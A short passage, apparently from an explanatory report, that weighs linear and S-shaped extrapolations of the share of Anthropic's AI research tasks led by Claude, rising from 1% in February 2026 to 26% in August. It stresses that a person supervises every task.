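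Extrapolating the 26% doesn't settle the question either. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches 90% in late 2027. An S-shaped curve, which new technologies often follow as they spread, can pass through the same two points and reach 90% in early 2027. The curve could also flatten well below 90% if the remaining tasks are much harder than the ones Claude has taken over. Even at 100%, a person would be supervising every task, because the 26% is the share of work that Claude leads. In August, Claude did none of Anthropic's AI research without human involvement.
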